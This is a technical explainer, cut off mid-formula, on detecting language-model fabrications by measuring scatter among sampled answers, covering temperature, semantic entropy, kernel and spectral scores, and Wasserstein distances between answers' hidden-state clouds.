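# Wasserstein distances between sampled outputs as signals of model fabrication

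## Sampling, fabrication and the Wasserstein distance

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its statements can be fluent but false or unsupported by any source. Most research papers call such statements hallucinations, but fabrications is a plainer word. They are hard to spot because they read like the rest of the text, and checking each one takes time and a reliable source. One family of detection methods therefore uses only the model itself. These methods ask it the same question several times and measure how much the answers differ. If the answers differ widely, the model may be fabricating.

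Measuring scatter requires a distance between pieces of text. One candidate is the Wasserstein distance, which comes from the mathematics of moving goods at the least cost. It treats each text, or collection of texts, as a heap of mass spread over points in a space, and measures the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other.

### How a model samples an answer

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function named softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives the standard formula, in which a token $t$ with logit $z_t$ receives the probability

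$$p(t) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. Suppose the vocabulary held only two tokens, with logits 2 and 1. At $T = 1$, the first token has a probability of 0.73. Halving the temperature raises that to 0.88, and doubling it lowers it to 0.62. As $T$ approaches zero, the first token's probability approaches 1, and the procedure becomes greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token.

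At any higher temperature, the system draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and computes new probabilities for the next position. Each step depends on the tokens already written, so one chance difference early on can change the rest of the answer. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens before drawing. *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) explains that very improbable tokens would otherwise occasionally appear and spoil the text. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds $p$.

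Running the whole procedure $K$ times on one prompt yields $K$ answers, each drawn from a probability distribution over all possible answers. A scatter score is meant to describe that distribution. There are far too many possible answers to write the distribution out in full, and five or ten draws give only a rough estimate of it.

Temperature affects how widely sampled outputs spread and how rough an estimate they give. According to *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence in Intelligent Tutoring* (2026), it changes how aggressively decoding explores the model's existing distribution, not the model's knowledge. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) tested models on questions they had already answered correctly, with ten trials per question at a range of temperatures. Accuracy still fell as temperature rose in every model and dataset.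 Small Llama models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model lost less. Scatter at a high temperature is therefore weak evidence that the model lacked the knowledge, and scores from different temperatures are not comparable.

A temperature of zero does not guarantee identical answers either. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines, 2025) reports that 1,000 runs of a large Qwen model at temperature 0 on the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" produced 80 different texts. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens and then differed on Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The differences arose because the server's load changes how many requests it processes together, which changes the order in which the hardware adds numbers and therefore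 the rounding errors. At that point, the outputs varied in wording but hardly in meaning.

People who use commercial models cannot always choose the temperature. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, lists temperature, top-p and top-k among the settings that Claude Opus 4.7 ignores. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a developer quotes an error message stating that a model accepts only the default temperature of 1. Users can still draw repeated answers from such models, but only at the setting the company has fixed.

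### Hidden states and embeddings

Comparing raw text would treat "Paris" and "It's Paris" as different answers, so most detectors compare vectors, which are lists of numbers that serve as coordinates. The model already produces vectors, since each of its layers computes one, called a hidden state, for every token. The last layer's hidden state at the current position is used to compute the logits for the next token. A token's hidden state also reflects the tokens before it, so the same word has different vectors in different sentences.

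An embedding is a vector that represents a token, a sentence or an answer, with similar meanings tending to have nearby vectors. Hidden states can serve as embeddings of tokens, and a separate model called a sentence transformer can turn a whole answer into a single vector. For one of their scores in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, Bouchard and Chauhan (2025) sample several answers at a non-zero temperature. They then average the cosine similarity (a measure of the angle between two vectors) between the original answer's vector and that of each sampled answer.

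The choice between sentence embeddings and hidden states depends partly on access. Sentence embeddings require only the text, whereas hidden states require access to the model's internals, which sellers of closed models generally withhold. The choice also depends on how much detail is needed. Ding, Hu and Fan (2026), in *Sample Transform Cost-Based Training-Free Hallucination Detector for Large Language Models*, argue that one vector per answer is a brittle summary of a long text, because the uncertainty may be in many separate places, such as a name or a step of arithmetic. They keep a vector for every generated token, taken from the model's middle layer.

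In either case, closeness only approximates similarity of meaning. Two drug names that differ by a letter may have nearby vectors, and a distance computed from those vectors cannot recover any difference they don't encode.

### Kinds of fabrication

Repeated sampling is sensitive to one kind of fabrication in particular. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call it confabulation. A confabulation is a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that it depends on irrelevant details such as the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. In their example, a model is asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib. Given identical instructions, it sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is not. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation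 in Large Language Models* attributes this behaviour to a lack of knowledge. The model still produces an answer, but nothing constrains it, so it changes from one draw to the next.

Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulation from errors with other causes, such as misconceptions learned from the training data and systematic failures of reasoning. A model can repeat these other errors every time it is sampled. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines such repeated errors. It compares the model's greedy answer with 15 more answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. If the greedy answer is wrong and all 15 others have the same meaning, the error is self-consistent. Two answers count as having the same meaning when a language-inference model judges that each implies the other. If even one of the 15 differs in meaning from the greedy answer, the error is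 classed as "inconsistent".

An answer is unstable if its meaning changes across random seeds, temperatures or paraphrases of the prompt, whether or not any version of it is true. A request for a good novel to read, for example, will produce unstable answers with nothing false in them. Instability is also a property of the prompt as a whole, so it cannot be used to tell whether a single answer is true. In the Sotorasib case, a scatter score gives one number for the question, which doesn't identify which of the two answers is right.

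The method rests on the hypothesis that when a model does not know an answer, its answers tend to vary across repeated samples. Here, a model "knows" an answer if it puts most of its probability on one meaning and that meaning is correct. A model can fall short of this by spreading its probability over many meanings or by concentrating it on a wrong one. The hypothesis depends on the first kind of failure being common. Farquhar and colleagues found support for this in models of the LLaMA 2 generation. Their score, semantic entropy, is computed by sampling several answers and grouping them by meaning. It predicted wrong answers better than methods that can also detect other kinds of error, and the researchers concluded that confabulations are a principal category of error.

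A detector, however, has to reason in reverse, from scatter to fabrication, and this can fail in two ways. Self-consistent errors produce no scatter, and Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy performed close to or below chance on them. True answers can also scatter when the question is open-ended or the temperature is high. How often either happens is an empirical question that the choice of distance can't settle.

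### The transport problem

The mathematics starts from a shipping problem. Peyré and Cuturi's *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) describes an operator with warehouses that hold fixed stocks of a raw material and factories that need fixed amounts of it. Shipping a unit from a given warehouse to a given factory has a set price. The operator wants the cheapest schedule that empties every warehouse and supplies every factory.

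Probability distributions take the place of stocks and needs. Let the first distribution put mass $a_i$ on each point $x_i$, and let the second put mass $b_j$ on each point $y_j$, where the masses on each side add up to 1. The ground cost $c(x_i, y_j)$ is the price of moving one unit of mass from $x_i$ to $y_j$. A transport plan is a table of amounts $P_{ij} \ge 0$, each stating how much mass goes from $x_i$ to $y_j$. The totals are fixed: row $i$ of the table must add up to $a_i$ and column $j$ to $b_j$, so that no mass appears or vanishes. The optimal transport cost is the smallest total that any such plan allows:

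$$\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, c(x_i, y_j)$$

A plan may split the mass at one point among several destinations. Gaspard Monge's original 1781 problem did not allow this, and Leonid Kantorovich introduced it in 1942. Splitting is essential for text because answers can differ in length. Five tokens that each carry a fifth of the mass cannot be matched one to one with eight tokens that each carry an eighth, but a plan that splits mass can always move all the mass from one answer to the other.

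Wasserstein distances are the case in which the ground cost comes from a distance $d$ between points. W1 uses the distance itself. W2 uses the squared distance and takes a square root at the end:

$$W_1 = \min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j), \qquad W_2 = \Big( \min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\, d(x_i, y_j)^2 \Big)^{1/2}$$

Both are metrics. The distance between two distributions is the same in either direction, is zero only when they are identical, and is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third distribution.

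A small example on a number line shows the calculation. The first distribution has half its mass at 0 and half at 1, and the second has half at 0 and half at 3. Two plans turn the first distribution into the second without splitting either half.

| Plan | Moves | Cost using distance | Cost using squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0 to 0, 1 to 3 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 2 = 1 | ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2 |
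| Crossed | 0 to 3, 1 to 0 | ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 | ½ × 9 + ½ × 1 = 5 |

The straight plan has the lower cost with both plain and squared distance, so W1 = 1 and W2 = √2, or about 1.41. The crossed plan has a higher cost because it moves half the mass from 0 to 3 and the other half from 1 to 0. Splitting the mass between the two plans does not help either. If a plan leaves an amount $t$ in place at 0, the fixed totals determine every other move, and the cost is $2 - 2t$ with plain distance and $5 - 6t$ with squared distance. Both are lowest when $t$ is at its maximum of one half. Peyré and Cuturi give the general rule for equal numbers of equally weighted points on a line, which is to sort both sets and match them in order. Vectors with hundreds of coordinates have no such order, so a computer must solve the full minimisation.

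W2 squares the length of each move, so unlike W1 it is more sensitive to a large change in a few places than to a slight change everywhere. In the worked example, one half of the mass moves by 2 and the other half stays in place. The average movement, W1, is 1, while W2 is 1.41. If the second distribution instead had half its mass at 1 and half at 2, each half would move by 1, and both distances would equal 1.

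### Why use transport at all?

Simpler comparisons use only the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same points. One of these is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. In the worked example it is ½, because both distributions put half their probability at 0 and the other half at different points. Moving the far point from 3 to 300 leaves total variation at ½, while W1 rises from 1 to 149.5. Peyré and Cuturi show that total variation is itself a transport cost, with a ground cost of 0 between identical points and 1 between any two different points, however far apart they are.

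*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), a paper on training image generators, compares two distributions, each spread evenly along one of two parallel line segments separated by a gap θ. W1 equals the size of the gap. For any nonzero gap, total variation is 1, the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the average logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities) is infinite, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric measure based on it) is log 2. All three reflect the lack of overlap, but none depends on how far apart the segments are.

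Hidden states present much the same problem as those segments. Token vectors from two differently worded answers seldom coincide exactly, so a measure based on overlap would give nearly every such pair its maximum value, whether the answers paraphrase or contradict each other. A transport distance can give paraphrases a smaller value than contradictions if the vectors place paraphrases closer together.

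### Where to take the distance

The same formula can compare different things. Ding and colleagues use it to compare two sampled answers to one prompt, representing each answer as a distribution that gives equal weight to each of its token vectors. Ten answers make 45 pairs, and they condense the distances for these pairs into scores such as AvgWD, the average.

The two distributions can also be two sets of answers, with each answer a single point. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) embeds each prompt together with its response, then reweights human-labelled responses from one model so that the collection is as close as possible, in Wasserstein distance, to the responses of a newer model. It does this to evaluate the newer model with few human labels, not to find fabrications, but the same method would also work for comparing one model's answers at two temperatures or under two phrasings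 of a question. Comparing just two answers in this way needs no transport plan, because the Wasserstein distance between two single points is the distance between them.

A third option is to measure the distance between an answer and its evidence, meaning the retrieved passages or source text that should support it. This distance reflects lack of support instead of scatter among answers, and computing it requires only one answer. In principle, it could flag a false answer that the model repeats consistently, since that answer may still be far from the evidence. But the method requires evidence, and it may miss an answer that contradicts a passage while using most of the same words.

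### Ranking and calibration

Researchers usually judge a detection score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that a randomly chosen fabrication scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer. Suppose two fabrications score 5 and 3, and two correct answers score 4 and 1. The fabrication scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. A perfect detector reaches 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Benchmarks often count every wrong answer as a fabrication, including self-consistent errors, which lowers the AUROC of any method that detects only confabulations.

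Calibration is agreement between a stated probability of error and the observed frequency of error. If a calibrated detector assigns a 20% risk to each of 100 answers, about 20 of them are wrong. AUROC does not test calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. Multiplying every Wasserstein distance by ten would leave AUROC unchanged. The distance has no natural upper limit, and its scale depends on the model and layer that supplied the vectors, so a value of 12 means little by itself. Bouchard and Chauhan similarly find unbounded scores built from token probabilities more useful for ranking answers than for interpreting a single answer. They convert their own scores to a range from 0 to 1, but this does not make the scores probabilities. A detector that gave 0.6 to every fabrication and 0.5 to every correct answer would have a perfect AUROC of 1, but its scores would be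 badly wrong as probabilities of error for both groups.

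## Entropy and semantic clustering methods

Several older methods also measure how much a model's sampled outputs differ from one another. Most compute an entropy, either over the exact texts or over their meanings. A Wasserstein score is worth adopting only if it ranks fabrications better than these methods do, or equally well with less computation.

### Token entropy

Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$ it is

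$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when one outcome has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, $\log n$, when all $n$ outcomes are equally likely.

In the simplest application to language models, each outcome is a complete answer. An answer's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its log-probability is the sum of the token log-probabilities. Detectors estimate the entropy by averaging the negative log-probability over sampled answers. This average depends heavily on length because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by a number below 1, so a long answer looks uncertain merely because it is long.

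Length-normalised entropy divides by the number of tokens. For $K$ sampled answers, where answer $y^k$ has $T_k$ tokens and $x$ is the prompt, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, give it as

$$H_{LN} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{1}{T_k}\sum_{t=1}^{T_k} \log p(y^k_t \mid y^k_{<t}, x)$$

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, point out that length normalisation assumes that expected uncertainty does not depend on length. This assumption can fail on trivia questions, where the right answer is usually a word or two and a long answer may well be less certain. In their tests, normalisation made a large difference on CoQA, a set of questions about a supplied passage, and none on the trivia set TriviaQA.

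Dividing by length does not correct for differences in wording. "France's capital is Paris" and "Paris is France's capital" are different token sequences, so splitting probability between them raises token entropy even though they mean the same thing. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with three answers that have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and an entropy of 0.94 nats. If the answers are "Paris", "Rome" and "London", 0.94 is a fair measure of the uncertainty. If they are "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London", one meaning has 0.9 of the probability, and the entropy over meanings is only 0.33, although token entropy is still 0.94. A correct answer with many possible phrasings can therefore have a higher token entropy than a fabrication with only one.

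### Semantic entropy step by step

Kuhn and colleagues introduced semantic entropy, which is the entropy of the distribution over the meanings of a model's answers. The first step in computing it is to sample answers, typically ten. Kuhn and colleagues got their best results at a temperature of 0.5, because lower temperatures produced too little variety and higher ones made the answers less accurate. Farquhar and colleagues later sampled at a temperature of 1 and found that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details.

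The next step is to test pairs of answers for mutual entailment, as in the definition of self-consistent errors. The language-inference model classifies each pair as entailment, neutral or contradiction in each direction. Both answers include the question, since "Paris" makes no claim by itself. Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, which is much smaller than the model under test, and checked its classifications against 300 hand-labelled answers. It was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA and 95.5% on CoQA. Farquhar and colleagues chose GPT-3.5 for this task.

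A greedy procedure then builds the clusters. It takes the answers one at a time, compares each with the first member of every existing cluster, and starts a new cluster if none matches.

Finally, each cluster $c$ receives the summed probability of its answers $s$, and the score is the entropy of those sums:

$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\log p(c \mid x)$$

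Kuhn and colleagues estimated semantic entropy by averaging $-\log p(c \mid x)$ over the clusters they found, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. Farquhar and colleagues first rescaled the cluster probabilities to sum to 1, then weighted each cluster by its probability. The rescaling is necessary because length normalisation can push a cluster's unscaled value above 1.

Farquhar and colleagues proposed discrete semantic entropy for models from companies that do not release token probabilities. It replaces $p(c \mid x)$ with the fraction of sampled answers in the cluster, and it performed about as well as the probability-weighted form. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, found that this is because the two forms assign almost the same probabilities to the clusters on average.

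The first results came from models that are now several generations old. Using the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, Kuhn and colleagues obtained an AUROC for semantic entropy of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA. Counting the distinct meanings gave 0.79 and 0.66. On TriviaQA, the ten samples contained an average of 3.89 meanings when the model's answer was wrong and 1.89 when it was right. In *Nature* in 2024, Farquhar and colleagues reported an average AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for length-normalised token entropy.

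Long answers are harder to cluster by meaning, because two paragraphs on the same subject seldom fully entail each other. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split the biographies into 150 factual claims. For each claim, they generated questions that it could answer, had GPT-4 answer each question three more times, and computed the discrete entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

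### A worked example

Suppose ten answers to one question fall into three meanings, with six answers in the first cluster, three in the second and one in the third. The discrete semantic entropy is

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 \text{ nats}$$

Ten answers would score $\ln 10$, or 2.30, if their meanings all differed, and 0 if they all had the same meaning, even a false one. Some researchers divide this score by the logarithm of the sample size to get a scale from 0 to 1, as *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) does. On that scale the example scores 0.39.

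The entropy depends only on the cluster sizes, not on how much the clusters differ in meaning. Suppose a model is asked ten times where a physicist was born. If six answers name Queens, three Brooklyn and one Manhattan, the entropy is 0.90 nats. It is also 0.90 nats if six name Queens, three Vienna and one Tokyo, although the first ten answers are all in New York City and the second ten span three continents.

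*Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a critical limitation. It argues that a model whose answers are different but closely related is less uncertain than one whose answers have nothing in common, and should get a lower uncertainty score. The argument is sound where a nearly correct answer is more likely to be acceptable than one that is far off. It is weaker for questions like the one about Sotorasib, where KRAS G12C and KRAS G12D are close in meaning but only one is correct. Any distance-based score, including a Wasserstein score, improves on entropy only to the extent that closeness between answers correlates with correctness.

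### Brittle cluster boundaries

Clustering also requires a yes-or-no decision about every borderline pair, and one decision can change the entropy a lot. If the entailment model treated Queens and Brooklyn as the same answer, the clusters would have nine members and one, and the entropy would fall from 0.90 to 0.33. If a difference in phrasing split the three Brooklyn answers into clusters of two and one, the entropy would rise to 1.09.

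In one such case, Farquhar and colleagues asked a LLaMA 2 model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and the sampled answers gave either "1998" or "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the test put the two answers in separate clusters and the method flagged a correct answer. *Position* (2026) argues that most uncertainty scores for language models are forms of clustering, and that such a score can be no better than its clusters.

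The greedy procedure's clusters can depend on the order in which it processes the answers. Suppose answer A matches B and B matches C, but A does not match C. Starting with B puts all three in one cluster, while starting with A puts C in its own cluster. *A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) aims to remove this dependence. It treats every judgement of equivalence as noisy, collects judgements for all pairs, and groups the texts with spectral clustering, which uses the eigenvectors of a matrix of connections. Liu proves that the estimated entropy converges to the true value as the number of texts grows. However, the user must supply or estimate the number of clusters, and the convergence guarantee is not much help with only ten answers.

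McCabe and colleagues compared automatic clusters with human ones on questions that have several correct answers. Where the answers had more than one meaning, clustering by entailment agreed with a human annotator on about 85% of pairs of answers. Clustering by embedding distance agreed on 66% to 82%, depending on the algorithm and the cut-off distance. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) nevertheless drops the entailment checks, which take time, and sets cluster boundaries by how compact the groups of embeddings are and how far apart they lie. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) lets an answer belong partly to several clusters, so a borderline answer changes the score gradually.

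### Too few samples

Ten draws can miss meanings that the model would sometimes produce. The discrete formula gives those meanings zero probability and the observed ones too much, so the distribution looks more concentrated than it is. McCabe and colleagues estimate when this happens by assuming that the second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. If there are more than four possible meanings, the rarest appears less than once on average in ten draws.

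Ecologists face the same problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed, and McCabe and colleagues borrow their solution. Let $n$ be the number of answers, $k$ the number of observed meanings and $f_1$ the number of meanings that appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage is $\hat{C} = 1 - f_1/n$, and the estimated total number of meanings, which they call the semantic alphabet size, is $k/\hat{C}$. In the 6/3/1 example one meaning appears once, so the coverage is 0.9 and the estimated total is 3.33 meanings. The Chao–Shen formula then corrects the entropy:

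$$\hat{H} = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat{C}p_i \log(\hat{C}p_i)}{1-(1-\hat{C}p_i)^n}$$

Multiplying each observed frequency $p_i$ by the coverage leaves some probability for unseen meanings. The denominator is the chance that a meaning with that reduced probability appears at least once in $n$ draws. Dividing by it gives extra weight to rare meanings to compensate for those the sample missed. The corrected entropy of the example is 1.06 nats.

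Good–Turing fails when all ten answers differ, because the estimated coverage is then zero. McCabe and colleagues combine it with a second estimate of the number of meanings, computed from the entailment probabilities. They tested five models on four datasets, taking the probability-weighted entropy of 100 samples as the true value. With ten samples, their correction had the smallest mean squared error in all 20 combinations of model and dataset. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it reduced the error from 1.64–2.04 to 0.69–0.83.

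This bias can affect AUROC because it lowers scores unequally. It is larger for prompts with many possible meanings, so it compresses the top of the scale, where confabulations should be. Correcting it improved detection. McCabe and colleagues ranked eleven methods by how well they flagged wrong answers, and the corrected entropy came fourth or fifth, while the uncorrected versions came between seventh and eleventh. Their estimate of the number of meanings, used alone as a score, ranked between first and fourth. They also warn that clustering mistakes can bias entropy upward by splitting paraphrases into separate clusters. The two errors may partly cancel, so correcting only one could make an individual score less accurate.

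### Replacing clusters with similarities

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, notes that clustering treats any two answers as either equivalent or not, which is the strongest possible assumption about how answers are related. Four other scores use degrees of similarity instead. The table compares their inputs and outputs with those of the entropy scores.

| Score | Input from the tested model | Second model | Output |
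|---|---|---|---|
| Length-normalised entropy | Token probabilities | None | One number per prompt, 0 or more |
| Semantic entropy | Answers and token probabilities (answers only in the discrete form) | Entailment model | One number per prompt, 0 or more |
| Kernel language entropy | Answers | Entailment model | One number per prompt, 0 or more |
| Semantic density | Answers and token probabilities | Entailment model | One number per answer, from 0 to 1; high means confident |
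| EigenScore | Hidden states | None | One number per prompt, with no fixed limits |
| Effective rank | Hidden states | None | One number per prompt, from 1 to the number of vectors |

Kernel language entropy starts from a matrix of pairwise similarities between answers. The matrix must have no negative eigenvalues, and its diagonal must sum to 1, so its eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ can be treated as probabilities. The score is their entropy, $-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i$, called the von Neumann entropy.

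Nikitin and colleagues build the matrix from entailment verdicts, scored 1 for entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. The weight $W_{ij}$ of the link between answers $i$ and $j$ is the sum of the scores in both directions. They then form the graph Laplacian $L = D - W$, where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of each answer's total weight. Their best version uses the heat kernel $e^{-tL}$, rescaled so that its diagonal adds up to 1. A larger $t$ spreads similarity further along chains of linked answers.

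A simpler matrix shows the effect on the 6/3/1 example. Its entries are $s_{ij}\sqrt{p_i p_j}$, where $p_i$ is the share of answers with meaning $i$ and $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of two meanings, from 0 to 1. If different meanings have a similarity of 0, the eigenvalues are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the score is 0.90 nats, the same as semantic entropy. The score falls to 0.71 if every two different meanings have a similarity of 0.5, and to 0 if they have a similarity of 1. Nikitin and colleagues prove that a suitable matrix can reproduce semantic entropy for any clustering.

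In a comparison across 60 combinations of model and dataset, kernel language entropy performed best overall. With the largest LLaMA 2 model, its AUROC was 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.87 on BioASQ, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for semantic entropy. With Falcon 40B on questions from Google searches, however, it scored 0.76 and semantic entropy scored 0.78. McCabe and colleagues ranked kernel language entropy between first and third, which supports the overall result. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (2026) has since applied the same kind of entropy to the alternative tokens within an answer.

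Semantic density gives each answer a score of its own instead of one number per prompt. Qiu and Miikkulainen (2024), in *Semantic Density*, define it by comparing a target answer $y_*$ with $M$ reference answers $y_i$:

$$SD(y_* \mid x) = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y_i \mid x)\,\big(1 - p_c - \tfrac{1}{2}p_n\big)}{\sum_{i=1}^{M} p(y_i \mid x)}$$

For each pair of target and reference, $p_c$ is the entailment model's probability that the two contradict each other, and $p_n$ is its probability that they are unrelated. An equivalent reference therefore contributes its full weight, an unrelated reference contributes half its weight, and a contradictory reference contributes nothing. If the three meanings in the example contradict one another and have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, each answer's density equals the probability of its meaning.

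Qiu and Miikkulainen report that semantic density had the best AUROC in 26 of 28 combinations of model and dataset. On TriviaQA, it scored between 0.83 and 0.87, while semantic entropy scored between 0.66 and 0.69. Part of that gap arises because they evaluated each distinct answer to a prompt separately, which disadvantages measures like semantic entropy that give every answer to a prompt the same score. Their experiment supports using semantic density to choose among answers, but it is weaker evidence that semantic density better identifies the questions on which a model will fabricate.

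### Spectral scores from hidden states

EigenScore and effective rank need no entailment model, because they work directly on hidden states. For EigenScore, Chen and colleagues sample ten answers and take the middle-layer hidden state at the last token of each. They centre these vectors and compute the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which has a row and a column for each answer. The score is the average logarithm of the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $\Sigma + \alpha I$:

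$$E = \frac{1}{K}\log\det(\Sigma + \alpha I) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\log \lambda_i$$

Adding $\alpha = 0.001$ to the diagonal avoids taking the logarithm of zero. Up to constants, the formula gives the entropy of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution with that covariance, so more widely spread points score higher.

In an idealised version of the 6/3/1 example, answers with the same meaning have identical vectors of length 1, answers with different meanings have perpendicular vectors, and centring changes nothing. Ten identical answers then score −5.99, ten different ones score about 0, and the 6/3/1 sample scores −4.55. An 8/1/1 sample scores almost the same, −4.63, because the score depends far more on the number of separate directions than on the number of answers in each. Real hidden states also differ slightly between paraphrases, and these small differences can raise the score too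 because the logarithm is steep near zero.

On LLaMA and OPT models, EigenScore's AUROC was up to 5.6 points higher than average word overlap's on CoQA and up to 8.9 points higher on SQuAD. Both datasets ask questions about passages. On TriviaQA, perplexity performed best, though it uses only the token probabilities of a single answer. Most TriviaQA answers are a word or two long, which leaves little room for the variation in wording that distorts token-based scores.

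*Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) puts hidden states from several answers, and optionally several layers, side by side in a matrix and calculates its effective rank. The matrix's singular values measure how far the vectors extend in each direction. The effective rank is $e^H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the singular values after each is divided by their sum. Wang and colleagues interpret it as the effective number of meanings. It is 2.82 in the idealised example and would fall towards 1 if the three vectors moved closer together, so unlike semantic entropy, it depends on distance. *D-Score* (2026) applies a similar idea to the hidden states of a single text, which avoids repeated sampling but measures spread within one text instead of disagreement among several.

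Wang and colleagues compared several of these scores on three small models and four datasets. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.75 to 0.77, depending on the model, which was 0.09 to 0.14 above length-normalised entropy. Effective rank scored at most about 0.005 higher than semantic entropy, and EigenScore was within 0.004 of semantic entropy on every model. Nearly all the improvement in this test therefore came from comparing meanings instead of token sequences, and very little came from not using clusters.

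Even the first of those gains does not appear in every study. McCabe and colleagues used newer models and had another language model judge whether answers were correct. Of their eleven methods, plain predictive entropy, which treats every wording as different, ranked third or fourth, while semantic entropy ranked seventh at best. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, tested 46 scores and found that their order changed substantially from one task or model to another. A Wasserstein score that beats semantic entropy on one benchmark may therefore not beat the best alternative on that same benchmark.

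## Wasserstein distances between pairs of sampled answers

Ding and colleagues detect fabrication by measuring the Wasserstein distance between pairs of sampled answers, which is how much work it takes to turn one answer into the other. Their method needs no training and no entailment model. It computes two scores from these distances, AvgWD and EigenWD, which respond very differently when all the distances grow or shrink together.

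### From ten answers to 45 distances

The detector samples ten answers at a temperature of 0.5 and records the middle-layer hidden state of every generated token except the marker that ends each answer. Hidden states in these models have thousands of coordinates, so the detector multiplies them all by one fixed random matrix that reduces each vector to 128 coordinates. This projection roughly preserves the relative distances between points and makes them faster to compute.

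An answer with $m$ tokens is now a cloud of $m$ points, each with mass $1/m$. For each of the 45 pairs, a solver computes W2 exactly, using straight-line distance between points. The results fill a symmetric matrix $D$ with zeros on its diagonal.

A token's hidden state depends only on that token and the text before it, so two answers that open with the same words have the same vectors until they diverge. If the answers are equally long, a transport plan can leave the mass on those shared vectors in place. After the answers diverge, even identical words have different vectors. The plan treats tokens as unordered points, so word order affects the distance only through the vectors.

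A difference at a single token affects the distance less in a long answer. Suppose two answers have $m$ tokens each and their vectors differ at only one token, by a distance $\delta$. Moving only that token's mass gives a mean squared displacement of $\delta^2/m$, so W2 is at most $\delta/\sqrt{m}$. This bound is $\delta/2$ for a four-token answer and $\delta/10$ for a hundred-token answer. W1 would shrink faster, to $\delta/100$ for the hundred-token answer, which is a reason to prefer W2 here. In practice, a changed token usually shifts the vectors after it too, which increases the distance, but a wrong dose at the end of a long paragraph has no later tokens to shift.

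### The two scores

AvgWD is the mean of the pairwise distances:

$$\text{AvgWD} = \frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j} D_{ij}$$

In the earlier example, ten answers split 6/3/1 among three meanings, so 27 of the 45 pairs differ in meaning. If answers with the same meaning are at distance 0 and all others are at distance $d$, AvgWD is $0.6d$. The score is 0.6 if the three meanings are Queens, Brooklyn and Manhattan and $d$ is 1, and 1.8 if they are Queens, Vienna and Tokyo and $d$ is 3. Semantic entropy is 0.90 nats in both cases.

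AvgWD also avoids the small-sample bias that McCabe and colleagues found in semantic entropy. If the answers are independent draws, its expected value is the average distance between two random answers from the model, regardless of sample size, although a single batch of ten can still be unrepresentative.

EigenWD measures how the distances are organised. The detector first converts each distance into a similarity between 0 and 1:

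$$S_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{D_{ij}^2}{2(b^2+\epsilon)}\right)$$

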